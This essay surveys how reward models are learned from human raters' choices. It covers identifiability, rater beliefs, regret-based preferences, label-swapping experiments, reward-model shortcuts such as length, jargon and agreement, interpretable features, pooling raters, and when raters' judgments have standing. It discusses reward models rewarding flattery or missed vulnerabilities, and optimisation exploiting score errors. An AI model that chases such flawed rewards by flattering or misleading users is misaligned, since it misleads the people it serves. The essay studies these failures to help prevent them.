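
### Replies to the argument

One reply to premises 4 and 5 is that the shortest description of someone's behaviour might *be* their real values and biases. A program for an absurd pair would then have to contain the reasonable pair to produce π, and a search for short programs should find the reasonable pair first. Armstrong and Mindermann would answer that a program can predict all of someone's behaviour without dividing it into values and mistakes, so including the division makes the program longer. Nobody has settled this, partly because a program's length depends on the language it is written in. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that their theorem is false in some artificial languages.

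The reply doesn't rule out the explanation with reversed signs, whose program would be only slightly longer. Physicists could also put two cancelling minus signs into any theory, but this doesn't discredit simplicity in physics, because physicists use the whole theory and the signs cancel. An AI system trained to maximise R would use only half of the explanation, and with the sign reversed it would pursue the opposite of what the person wants.

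A more practical reply is that people infer one another's preferences all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share normative assumptions. That seems right, and it makes the problem smaller in practice. Nearly everyone would accept that Ben doesn't systematically choose what he hates, which rules out the last explanation in the table. But he might still mistake confidence for correctness, and that is the explanation a developer needs to know about.

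A researcher can investigate that possibility with tasks where Ben's goal is known. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) proposes learning people's biases from such tasks, then using them to infer what the same people want in other tasks. For example, the researcher could pay Ben a bonus for each correct choice on questions with known answers. If he still picked confident falsehoods, he would probably be making a mistake. But the researcher would have to assume that he makes the same mistake without a bonus, when he may care less about being correct.

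Economists similarly have to assume either people's rewards or their beliefs before they can infer the other from choices. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a study of professional tennis players in which researchers assumed that a server wants to win the game. They could then infer from the direction of the serves what each player believed about the chance of winning. Economists can also assume that people's beliefs are accurate and infer their rewards.

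Biases can even help an observer who knows about them infer what a person prefers. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a person can head towards either of two rewards but risks falling into a hole. A rational person avoids the hole whichever reward is larger, so their behaviour doesn't show which one they prefer. An optimist takes the risk and goes for the larger reward, which reveals their preference.

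Another approach is to change the rewards a person receives and see how they respond. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) proposes this because a biased person in one environment can behave exactly like an unbiased person in another where the rewards have a different scale.

All these methods depend on a model of how people turn values into behaviour, and the model will be partly wrong. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) consider the relationship between values and behaviour too complex for any simple model to capture fully. They work out exactly how far behaviour can depart from the standard models before the inferred rewards become misleading.

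### Judging what the rater believes happened

A developer who knows what a rater believed about an output can credit the rater's approval to the output the rater thought they saw instead of the real one. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) develops this idea, starting from an early experiment in which an AI system was learning to grasp a ball with a simulated robot hand. The raters, watching on video, sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. A developer who knew the raters believed the hand had grasped the ball could conclude that they valued grasping, and reward that.

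In their model, each output has some amount of each feature, the rater believes it has certain amounts, and the two may differ. The same values apply to both:

true value = sum of (actual amount of each feature × its value to the rater)

rater's score = sum of (believed amount of each feature × its value to the rater)

A developer who knows the believed amounts can work out the values from the scores, then apply those values to the actual amounts.

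In one of their examples, a person reviews blocks of code. The table shows how much of each feature the reviewer believes each block has. The scores are invented here to complete the example.

| Code block | Vulnerability | Syntax errors | Simplicity | Validity | Reviewer's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

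Block 4's score implies that validity is worth 3. It then follows from block 1 that a syntax error is worth −2, and from block 2 that simplicity is worth 1. Block 3's score is consistent with these values. Block 4 also contains a security vulnerability, but the reviewer missed it. Because the reviewer never believes that a vulnerability is present, the scores contain no information about how the reviewer would score one, and even a rule that rewards vulnerabilities would fit them perfectly.

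If a fifth block has the same features as block 4, but this time the reviewer notices the vulnerability and scores the block −2, then a vulnerability must be worth −2 − 3 = −5. Block 4's true value is therefore also −2, although the reviewer scored it 3. A reward model with no information about the reviewer's beliefs would treat 3 and −2 as two noisy scores for the same features.

The general condition is that the rater's beliefs about the features of the rated cases must vary enough to determine the value of every feature that could really occur. Lang and Forré call a model that meets this condition "complete". The rater can misjudge some cases if the developer knows about the mistakes and other cases supply the missing information.

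Knowing about the mistakes is the difficult part, because Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies that the developer can't infer both beliefs and values from the scores alone. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) lists earlier attempts to infer the two together, which also need assumptions about how people reason. Lang and Forré first assume that the developer knows the rater's beliefs exactly, then let the developer use a substitute model if it is flexible enough to represent any combination of true values and scores that the rater's real beliefs allow. If the substitute is also complete, it gives the right values. But a more flexible model usually needs more varied cases to be complete.

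They propose, as future work, building the substitute from the internal representations of a large AI model, which may already contain most of the concepts people use. In Ben's case, the substitute would have to represent his belief that confident answers are correct. If it did, his choices would support a reward for correctness, whereas an ordinary reward model would learn from them to prefer the confident answer even when it is wrong.

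### Summed reward or regret

The way raters turn values into choices is also uncertain when the outputs are sequences of actions. In games and robotics, raters often compare two short clips of behaviour. Most methods assume that people prefer the clip with the larger sum of rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge by regret instead, meaning how far the actions fall short of the best available. When actions have predictable results,

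regret = V(start) − (rewards in the clip + V(end))

V is the most reward still obtainable from a given position. The chance that a rater prefers clip 1 is the logistic function of clip 2's regret minus clip 1's regret.

Suppose a delivery van loses a point for every step and starts five steps from its destination. In one clip it drives two steps closer, and in the other, two steps further away. The rewards in each clip sum to −2, so a rater who sums rewards is indifferent. The first clip's regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 and the second's is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. A rater who judges by regret prefers the first clip 98% of the time.

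When raters compare summed reward, their choices also may not identify the reward function. Suppose the van gained a point at every step instead of losing one. Each clip's sum would change from −2 to 2, and a rater who compares sums would make the same choices as before. But the best plan would now be to drive around forever and never arrive. Because the choices fit both reward functions, a developer could learn the wrong one and get the opposite of the intended behaviour.

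A rater's choices also may not show whether a gamble is worth taking. For example, a rater might judge a safe option worth 0 and a gamble with equal chances of winning W and losing 10. A rater who compares outcomes and never makes a mistake prefers a win to the safe option and the safe option to a loss, whether W is 9 or 11, even though the gamble is worth taking only if W is above 10. A rater who judges by regret prefers the decision to gamble if W is 11, even when it loses, and the decision to play safe if W is 9.

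A rater's mistakes can supply some of the missing information. If they follow the logistic formula, they become rarer as the gap in reward grows, so their frequency reveals how large W is. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) similarly argues that if an observer assumes only that the average loss from mistakes shrinks towards zero as someone learns a task, the learner's behaviour reveals the preferred action in each situation but not how the other actions rank. Mistakes don't help with the van, because adding the same amount to every step doesn't change any probabilities.

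Knox and colleagues prove that if people choose by regret, unlimited choices always determine which behaviour is best. To test which rule people follow, they taught participants a delivery game in which the rewards were sums of money, so the values were known and only the rule was in question. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The average loss was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. This means the regret model typically gave people's actual choices a probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for summed reward and 50% for guessing.

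Regret describes people's choices better than summed reward does, but neither model predicts individual choices well. Stronger evidence for regret comes from pairs with the same difference in summed reward, where people still tended to prefer the clip that left the van better placed. Summed reward can't explain that preference. The regret model assumes that raters can recognise good decisions, which Knox and colleagues expect to be less true where raters lack expertise.

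A developer who assumes the wrong rule misreads the scores. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the case where raters judge by regret but the developer assumes they judge by summed reward. The algorithm then learns how much worse each action is than the best one, and the developer mistakes this for the reward. In the van example, a step towards the destination would score 0 and a step away −2, although each has a true reward of −1. A van that always took the highest-scoring step would still drive well, but the scores would not reflect the true reward of a journey.

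The distinction matters more for AI agents that carry out long tasks than for ordinary chatbots. A rater might judge an agent by either the result so far or the quality of its decisions, whereas developers usually treat each chatbot reply as a single step.

### Teaching raters the assumed rule

Developers could also train raters to follow the rule that the algorithm assumes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tried this with a similar delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They wanted to change how people turned values into choices without changing the values. Some participants saw each clip's summed reward or regret. Others learned to calculate one of these and practised with feedback. The researchers changed only the question for a third group, from "Which path do you prefer?" to one about "better immediate outcomes" or "better decision-making".

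| Method | Rule taught | People (taught / control) | Choices moved towards the rule | Learned reward function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show the figure | Summed reward | 39 / 42 | Yes | Better |
| Show the figure | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes | Better |
| Train, same game | Summed reward | 10 / 10 | Yes | Worse |
| Train, same game | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes | Better |
| Train, then a new game | Summed reward | 10 / 10 | Yes | Better |
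| Train, then a new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | No | Better |
| Change the question | Summed reward | 9 / 9 | Slightly | Better |
| Change the question | Regret | 9 / 9 | Not significantly | Better |

Showing the figure worked well, but it is only a proof of concept, because a developer who could calculate the figure would already know the reward function. Training is more practical, but regret training failed to carry over to a new game with different rewards, perhaps because calculating regret is tiring. Participants in that group said it was harder to concentrate and to follow the rule. Training may also have had little effect because untrained people already followed regret fairly closely.

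Training people to sum rewards had the opposite problem. The trainees followed the rule, but the reward function learned from their choices was worse than the one learned from the control group's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues blame the poor identifiability of summed reward. They nevertheless conclude that all the training produced better reward functions, which contradicts this result. Even when raters follow the assumed rule perfectly, their choices must also contain enough information to recover the values.

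Most of these groups had only nine or ten people. The significance tests compare individual choices, so they overstate the certainty if each person has a consistent style. In the new game, regret training improved the learned reward function without moving people's choices towards regret, so some of the improvements may be due to chance.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tested question wording in a game with tunnels that sent the van to random places. They asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to get people to judge a path by its rewards and where the van ended up, including the effects of luck. People's choices did not shift significantly in that direction, but they did shift significantly towards regret, which ignores luck. Developers therefore can't assume that changing the question will lead raters to use the intended rule.

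## What a reward model learns from raters' choices

A reward model learns from a finite set of choices, and training gives weight to any cue that helps predict those choices. The model may learn the cue the rater used or another that usually accompanies it, as confidence accompanied correctness in the boiling-point example. To find out which, researchers measure the model's accuracy on new pairs, change one attribute of a response at a time, select outputs that the model scores highly, or examine the features inside the model.

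### Accuracy on new pairs

Oprea and Bâra trained ten language models as reward models on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of choices between chatbot responses. On new pairs, none reached an AUC of 0.74 (guessing scores 0.5). All ten improved when the researchers also gave them four cues: a response's length, its toxicity, whether it was a refusal, and how close its meaning was to the prompt's. The best reached 0.84. Each cue had only a weak effect alone, but combinations of cues influenced the scores. As with any recovered rule, better predictions don't show that raters used these cues.

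A reward model can also change a good deal without losing much accuracy. Wu, who had secretly swapped people's answers in the choice blindness experiment, also reversed the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of HH-RLHF's 160,800 training pairs. Wu then trained reward models on the altered data and tested them on 8,552 pairs with their original labels.

Some loss of signal is inevitable. If raters choose A over B with probability p, and someone swaps a share s of the labels, A wins in the training data with probability

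p′ = ½ + (1 − 2s)(p − ½)

With clean labels, a pair with p = 0.69 has a Bradley-Terry score gap of 0.8. The second column of the table shows how this gap should shrink. The other columns give Wu's measurements, and the accuracy figures are for DeBERTa, the smaller of the two models tested.

| Labels swapped | Expected gap for the example pair | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | Correlation between length and score |
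|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | – | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.63 | 0.9 | 0.22 |
| 20% | 0.46 | 2.5 | 0.22 |
| 30% | 0.31 | 4.5 | 0.29 |
| 50% | 0 | 17.4 | 0.15 |

Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, and random swaps don't reverse the expected order until more than half the labels are wrong. Unsurprisingly, then, accuracy holds up while the score gaps shrink. The average gap between chosen and rejected responses halved when Wu had swapped about 16% of the labels for DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and about 33% for Gemma (2 billion). A developer could notice the smaller gaps only by comparing them with those of a model trained on clean labels.

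At 10%, accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, but the model ranked about 11% of the test pairs differently from the clean model. Roughly 6% of pairs must therefore have gone from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between training runs.

In Wu, the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between response length and score is 0.16 with clean labels, rises to 0.29 with 30% of labels swapped, and falls back to 0.15 with 50% swapped. Wu reports that the link grows from 0.16 to 0.39 at 50%, but the 0.39 is a rank correlation, which uses only the order of the values, so it isn't comparable with the 0.16. Labels swapped half the time contain no information about what raters prefer. If longer responses still tend to score higher, as the 0.39 suggests, that tendency must come from the model or the training process. A length bias in a reward model is therefore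 not proof that its raters favoured long answers.

It also matters which labels are wrong. Wu ran two more tests, swapping the 30% of pairs with the largest score gaps in one and the 30% with the smallest in the other. Swapping the close pairs nearly destroyed the signal, and DeBERTa then ranked 40% of test pairs differently from the clean model, compared with 23% after swapping the clear pairs. Wu's explanation is that close pairs contribute most to learning. The result is puzzling, because choices between nearly equal responses should be almost random, so reversing them should change little. If the result holds up, it is a problem for human data, since people's answers are least stable on close pairs.

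### Changing one attribute at a time

A researcher can test whether a reward model relies on length by comparing its scores for two versions of a response that differ in length and little else. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. A language model rewrote each response to exaggerate one feature, then rewrote the result to remove the exaggeration. Comparing the two rewrites cancels out side effects of rewriting, such as a smoother style. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the researchers compared the majority choice with the scores of four reward models.

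The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs on average. Disagreement was highest for jargon and vagueness, at above 50%, and lowest for lists, at about 15%. Across the five features, the reward models tended to prefer responses with more of the feature (average correlation +0.36), while people slightly preferred responses with less of it (−0.12).

The training data may be part of the cause. The four models had learned from the same collection of preferences, and the researchers examined 2,500 pairs from it. When only one response in a pair used jargon, raters had chosen that response 54.4% of the time. For lists the figure was 65.5%. A reward model that learned a 54.4% preference exactly would add about 0.18 points for jargon. That small bonus would decide the order of every pair that differs only in jargon. Because the researchers counted which version scored higher,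 not by how much, their test can turn a slight tendency into a 100% preference, which makes the reward models' reliance on jargon look stronger than it is. The models still disagree with people, who mostly preferred the plainer version when jargon was the main difference.

The test also used different raters from those who had labelled the training data, so some disagreement may reflect different tastes. Rewriting rarely changes only one thing. In the paper's example for length, "strengthens muscles" becomes "muscular fortification through resistance training", which adds jargon and information as well as words.

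Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to remove the shortcuts. They exaggerated one feature in rejected responses, kept the original chosen responses as the winners, and trained the reward models further on these pairs. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, mostly because of large improvements on vagueness and jargon. Disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for agreement with the user, two features the models had not previously favoured more than people did. Scores on RewardBench, a standard accuracy test, hardly changed, even though the models now treated several features differently.

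More recent work uses edits to correct a model during training or to explain its scores. When the chosen response is much longer than the rejected one, *DynaCF* (2026) shortens it but keeps the main answer, to measure how much the score depends on length. The result helps determine how much weight that comparison gets in training. In *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a language model reads two responses and proposes a behaviour that might account for the difference in score. The researchers then add that behaviour to the lower-scoring response and remove it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes if the first edit raises the score and the second lowers it.

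GPT-4o's explanations passed both tests only 35–38% of the time, depending on the reward model. Those from a smaller language model trained on the results of such tests passed 38–48% of the time. Clumsy edits may have caused some failures, but the low rates support the earlier concern that language models propose plausible reasons that played little part in the result. The tests also examine only the reward model, not the raters. If adding a bulleted list raises the score, the raters may have liked either the lists themselves or the well-organised answers that happened to contain them.

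### Selecting outputs for high scores

A reward model in use has to pick out good responses from many new ones. The simplest way to do this is best-of-N selection, in which a language model generates N responses to a prompt and the reward model selects the one it scores highest. Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts and selected among them using reward models trained on either clean or swapped labels. Wu then scored the selected responses with the reward model trained on clean labels.

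With clean labels, selection raised the judge's score by 0.335. The gain shrank as Wu swapped more labels, and at 50% selection did no better than picking a response at random. Yet the scores from every corrupted model kept rising as N grew, as if the responses were getting better.

The top score is expected to rise this way even if the scores are meaningless. If scores are random draws from a normal distribution, the highest of four is on average about 1.0 standard deviation above the mean, and the highest of 64 is about 2.3 above it. A rising score therefore shows only that the search found responses this reward model rates highly. A developer needs a separate judge to learn whether those responses are better.

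Wu used the clean reward model as the judge, so it graded its own selections as well as those of the corrupted models. Its grades would also reflect any shortcuts it had learned from HH-RLHF. The experiment shows that swapped labels move selection away from the clean model's standard. Testing whether either kind of model selects what its raters would have chosen would require showing the selected responses to those raters.

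### Features inside reward models

Researchers can also examine a reward model's internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, the tool Movva and colleagues used to find features that distinguish pairs of texts. Here it splits the activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, make these features part of the reward model. Their design, SARM, works as follows:

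1. Train a sparse autoencoder on activity from the middle layer of a Llama language model as it reads ordinary text. The larger version has about 65,000 features, of which 192 are active for any one response.
2. Discard the layers above, and compute the reward directly from the features.
3. Train the feature weights, along with the layers below the autoencoder, on human preferences with the usual Bradley-Terry loss.

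The reward is then a weighted sum:

r = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₘzₘ

Each z is the strength of a feature and each w is its weight. The equation has the same form as those Hoffman fitted to his judges, except that the cues come from the network. SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for a conventional reward model from the makers of SARM's preference dataset, so the readable form did not lower accuracy.

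GPT-4o named the features after reading passages that activated them. Features it called "calculations and programming" and "ethical considerations" have positive weights, and those for offensive language and harmful advice have negative ones. The names are approximate. For example, one passage listed under "ethical considerations" is an offer to answer any other questions, a stock closing line in chatbot responses. The positive weight on that feature might reward ethical caution, polite endings or both.

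Zhang and colleagues also increased the weight of the feature most closely linked to safety. Scores rose for safe responses to dangerous requests and hardly changed for other responses. The rise follows from the formula, because a larger weight must change the score wherever the feature is active. The result is useful because it shows that the feature was active mostly on safe responses to dangerous requests, as it should have been.

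Other projects use the same tool differently. *SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) builds a small reward model from 256 features, half more often active in preferred responses and half in rejected ones. *SAFER* (2025) finds features that differ strongly between chosen and rejected responses, and keeps those GPT-4o rates as most relevant to safety. *SteerRM* (2026) finds features in existing reward models that respond to formatting, and suppresses them.

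Choosing features by comparing preferred with rejected texts can mislead when the two groups also differ in length. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) sorts reasoning texts by reward, and the high-reward texts are much longer. A feature that separates the two groups could reflect good reasoning, or only that a text is long enough to reach an answer.

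None of these projects compares the features with raters' reasons for their choices. They select features by their relation to the labels or to a known type of content, and mostly have a language model name them. An early attempt by Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023), *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, had a similar limit. In one task they rewarded a language model for using words that people had rated as positive, so they knew the exact rule and could compare it with the feedback implied by the model's internal activity. But they checked the individual features against GPT-4's descriptions. Movva and colleagues did use raters' explanations, but their features came from the texts and not from a trained reward model. The missing experiment would test whether the features that raise a response's score in a trained reward model match what raters wrote about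 that response.

### Comparing a model's reasons with the raters'

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes that kind of comparison for generative reward models, which write out reasons before giving a verdict. It compares the models' critiques with those written by human raters. The paper summarises the share of correct verdicts that rested on flawed critiques as 20–30%, though it was 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for one smaller model. The mismatch was rare in mathematics, where a wrong derivation seldom produces the right number. A verdict has only two possible values, so a model with a bad reason can still be right half the time.

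Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, measured how many of the raters' reasons a model finds. They split each rater's written explanation into three to seven separate points and asked 19 language models to list five reasons for their own verdicts. Another model matched the two lists, using each reason only once. The measure is

rationale consistency = average of (rater's points matched / rater's points)

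The best models scored about 0.4. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini chose the preferred response about equally often, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. In one case, a user asked for advertisements with a limit of 100, which the rater took to mean 100 characters. Both models correctly chose the second response. o3's rationale cited the first response's breach of the limit, while o3-mini's cited the second response's emojis and its heading, which promised ads under 100 characters.

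A score of 0.4 is better than it may look, because a model that can list only five reasons can match at most 71% of an explanation that gives seven. Two human raters wouldn't give identical reasons either, so the score is hard to interpret without knowing how closely theirs would match.

Training a reward model on choices alone can improve its verdicts while its reasons become less like the raters'. When the researchers trained a generative reward model only to choose the right response, its rationale consistency fell from 0.25 to 0.21, and the share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. When they also rewarded the model for matching the raters' reasons, consistency rose to 0.37. This also raised accuracy on JudgeBench, a test of difficult judgments, from 70% to 79% for one model and from 76% to 82% for another.

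The improvement in reasons transferred poorly to creative writing judged by other people, where consistency rose only from 0.24 to 0.25. Matching lists of reasons also don't prove that the decision rules match, because a language model's stated reasons may have little influence on its verdict, and Wu's participants sometimes gave specific reasons for choices they had never made. The method can teach how raters explain their choices, which is useful to the extent that those explanations are accurate.

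### Pooling raters with different rules

These tests treat the raters as if they shared a rule, but developers usually train one reward model on choices from many people. Suppose Ana picks the correct answer, and tosses a coin if both answers are correct or both are wrong. Carla picks the shorter answer, and tosses a coin if the lengths are equal. Each labels half of the data, which contain every pairing of six kinds of answer equally often. The table shows how often they choose each kind.

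| Answer | Wins with Ana | Wins with Carla | Wins in the pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| Correct, 200 words | 80% | 50% | 65% |
| Wrong, 100 words | 20% | 90% | 55% |
| Correct, 300 words | 80% | 10% | 45% |
| Wrong, 200 words | 20% | 50% | 35% |
| Wrong, 300 words | 20% | 10% | 15% |

If every pair is compared equally often, Bradley-Terry scores rank the answers in the order of the last column. This matches the ranking given by the Borda count from voting theory, which orders options by their average win rate. A wrong answer of 100 words beats a correct one of 300, but loses to a correct one of 200.

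If the reward is a weighted sum, the best fit gives about 1.34 points for being correct and subtracts about 0.90 for every hundred words, so correctness offsets about 150 extra words. Neither rater makes this trade, since Ana would never choose a wrong answer because it was short, and Carla would never choose a longer one because it was correct. If a question needs 300 words to answer correctly, training on this reward favours a short wrong answer. A researcher who read the weights as a description of the raters would wrongly conclude that they balance accuracy against brevity.

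Pooling raters' choices can also produce circular preferences (A over B, B over C, and C over A), even when no individual rater has them. The same can happen with one person's choices if their ranking changes. Assigning each response a single score cannot reproduce circular preferences.

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, ask how this problem depends on the amount of detail a reward model can register. A reward model computes its score from an internal representation of the response, so two responses with the same representation must get the same score. The researchers prove that the excess loss, meaning the loss beyond what perfect knowledge of the pooled choices would leave, splits exactly into two parts:

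excess loss = embedding loss + agreement cost

The embedding loss comes from treating different responses as identical, and the loss of agreement comes from forcing the remaining preferences into a single score when they don't fit one.

In their example, three responses each have two yes-or-no features, with values (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The pooled preferences form a cycle in which each response beats the next one two times out of three. The losses below are calculated from their formula and averaged over pairs of different responses.

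| Features the model registers | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 0.057 | 0 | 0.057 |
| Both | 0 | 0.057 | 0.057 |

A model that registers only the first feature can't distinguish the first response from the third. The apparent preferences among the remaining groups are all 50–50, so equal scores fit them perfectly. A model that registers both features can distinguish all three responses, but equal scores are still the best it can do, so adding the second feature moves the loss from one part to the other without reducing it.

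More generally, Dong and colleagues prove that a more detailed representation lowers the minimum embedding loss but can expose more circular preferences. They conclude that the best level of detail depends on the dataset, and that a reward model can have too much or too little. In tests on simulated choices, joke ratings and sushi rankings, the total loss was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

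The split alone doesn't show that more detail can be harmful. A reward model with a richer representation can ignore the extra detail and give the same scores, so with unlimited data and perfect fitting its total loss can't be higher. If the total rises, the cause must be limited data, imperfect fitting or a restriction on the scores. It is clearer that a better representation cannot remove the agreement cost. Once a model can distinguish all the responses, any remaining loss comes from using one score for raters who disagree.

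Dong and colleagues also consider repeated rounds of training, in which the language model shifts towards higher-scoring responses and the reward model learns from the new ones. They prove that neither source of loss is guaranteed to shrink each round. The process can settle only when all the remaining responses have the same score. This isn't a sign that training has failed, because even with a perfect reward the search would stop only when there were no higher scores to find.

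A reward model that registered correctness but not length would always score correct answers higher, as Ana would want, and treat Carla's choices as noise. One that registered both would predict the pooled choices better, but it would sometimes score a short incorrect answer above a longer correct one, and it still wouldn't separate the two raters' rules. To recover each rule, a developer would need to record who made each choice and collect enough choices from each person.

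## When a recovered rule is the right target

Suppose a developer does record who made each choice, and recovers both Ana's rule and Carla's exactly. The developer still has to decide whether to train a system toward Ana's rule, Carla's or neither. The case for training toward a recovered rule depends on five premises:

1. The rater has a stable rule for the kind of question at hand.
2. The recovered rule matches the rater's own beyond the cases used to fit it, including on the outputs that training will produce.
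3. The rater had the information the rule needs.
4. The overseer would stand by the rule on reflection.
5. The rater's judgment has standing on the question, which means that it gives the developer a reason to act on it.

If all five are true, the developer has good reason to train toward the rule. Experiments can test whether a rule is stable, whether it matches the rater and whether the rater knew enough. Endorsement and standing concern what people ought to do, which choices alone can't establish, however many are collected.

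### Stability and match

People's preferences change for many reasons. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) mentions learning new facts, adapting to what is available, reflecting on one's values and deliberately acquiring a taste, for instance by practising an art form. A reward model doesn't change with them. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that developers fix the training signal when they collect the choices, so the finished system keeps acting on preferences that may be out of date.

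This objection is serious only if the rule has to last a long time or apply to many kinds of situation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that in narrow settings, such as buying groceries or doing maths homework, people usually know how to trade one value against another, so a single score can represent their preferences. A rater's way of checking arithmetic will probably change more slowly than their opinions about politics. On contested questions, the developer needs evidence that the rater's preferences are stable. Ghafouri and colleagues list four signs of a genuine preference: it stays the same over time, doesn't change when the question is reworded, predicts what the person does and fits their related attitudes.

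A recovered rule that matches the rater on new pairs from the same source can still reward bad answers in training, because training searches for outputs that the rule scores highly. Suppose a rule scores 98% of a model's answers as the rater would, but mistakenly scores the other 2% above all the rest. If the developer generates 64 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, it will be an overrated answer whenever the 64 include at least one. The chance of that is 1 − 0.98⁶⁴, or about 73%.

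No finite test can exclude this. The developer can reduce the risk by asking the rater to judge the selected answers and refitting the rule, by searching less hard, or by using the system only for a narrow task. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour narrow use, because they think reward models are unlikely to work outside the context in which raters gave their judgments. Whether a rule matches the rater well enough therefore depends on its purpose, and a rule that is good enough to rank four answers may be unsafe for choosing among 64.

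### What the rater knew

Raters often lack information that their own rule requires, like a code reviewer who would have penalised a security vulnerability but didn't notice it. Ghafouri and colleagues worry that a health assistant could learn to say what patients find comforting in the moment instead of what helps them over time. A patient who rates advice right after reading it can't yet know whether it works.

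Sometimes the developer can supply what is missing, for example by asking the patient again a month later. If that is impossible, the developer might aim at what the rater would prefer with better information, perhaps by modelling the rater's beliefs. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider such "informed preferences" a partial solution, suitable when people would change their minds only because they had learned something. However, this approach requires predicting a judgment the rater never made. Asking again later is safer, but it works only when the results of the advice appear soon enough.

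### Endorsement on reflection

Recovering a rule has an advantage over fitting an ordinary reward model because a company can decide whether to endorse the rule, which it can't sensibly do with billions of parameters. For example, it can consider whether one factual error should cancel out 450 extra words, and might reject that trade-off for medical questions.

The words "on reflection" are a problem because they let someone replace what people say with a guess at what they would say. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) relies heavily on reflection. It argues that human preferences, even coherent ones, often push societies towards dysfunction. It argues that AI should instead meet the standards people hold when they think about the AI they want, such as being accurate rather than flattering. Most people would probably agree with that example, but a developer who felt sure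 they knew everyone's considered views could dismiss any inconvenient rating as a flaw.

OpenAI tries to limit this kind of guessing in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage about a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model may raise that possibility, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. The same limit makes sense for predictions about overseers. A developer should count a rule as endorsed only after a real overseer has seen the rule and cases where it conflicts with their first reaction, and has accepted it. The overseer should also see how a model applies the rule, since a sensible wording can still lead to surprising verdicts.

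### Coyne's three roles

Raters are usually paid strangers, so it isn't obvious why a developer should defer to them. Coyne describes three roles that could give their judgments weight.

In the role Coyne calls extension, raters apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers don't have time to review. A rater should answer as the designers would, and the designers can overrule any answer they disagree with. The clearest example is InstructGPT, whose developers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. They selected raters partly for agreement with the researchers, with a soft cut-off of 75%, and answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room.

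Raters can instead provide evidence, which gives the designers a reason to change their minds. This evidence may concern a fact, such as whether a dose is safe, or a community's views, such as whether people find a word offensive. A doctor's opinion on doses counts because of what doctors know. To learn about offensiveness, a developer can consult people who know the community well or poll a representative sample of it. Coyne places Anthropic's early work in this category because the researchers let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter them by agreement.

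Finally, raters can have authority, meaning that their decision gives the designers a reason to act on it even if the designers think it is mistaken. Coyne compares a group of raters with this authority to a "mini-legislature". A single rater doesn't have it, but a group may acquire it if its members are a random or representative sample of the public and the company agrees to be bound by their decision.

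Coyne argues that people whom a company recruits, instructs and pays can still have authority over it, because the company could keep its distance once it has set up the process, as governments do with the independent agencies they create to supervise government. This works only if the company does keep its distance. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people about how its models should behave. It found that they largely agreed with its Model Spec, and it adopted changes based on the disagreements. OpenAI made the decisions, so the public provided evidence but did not exercise authority.

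### What counts as an error

When a rater marks a joke as inoffensive but the designers find it offensive, the rater's role determines whether the rating is an error.

| Role | The answer is wrong if | Whom to recruit |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | The designers would have answered differently | People who judge as the designers do |
| Evidence about a fact | It is false | People with the relevant knowledge |
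| Evidence about a community's views | It misreports those views or, in a poll, the rater's own | A representative sample, or people who know the community |
| Authority | It isn't a reasonable reading of the question, or isn't what the rater meant | A random or representative group |

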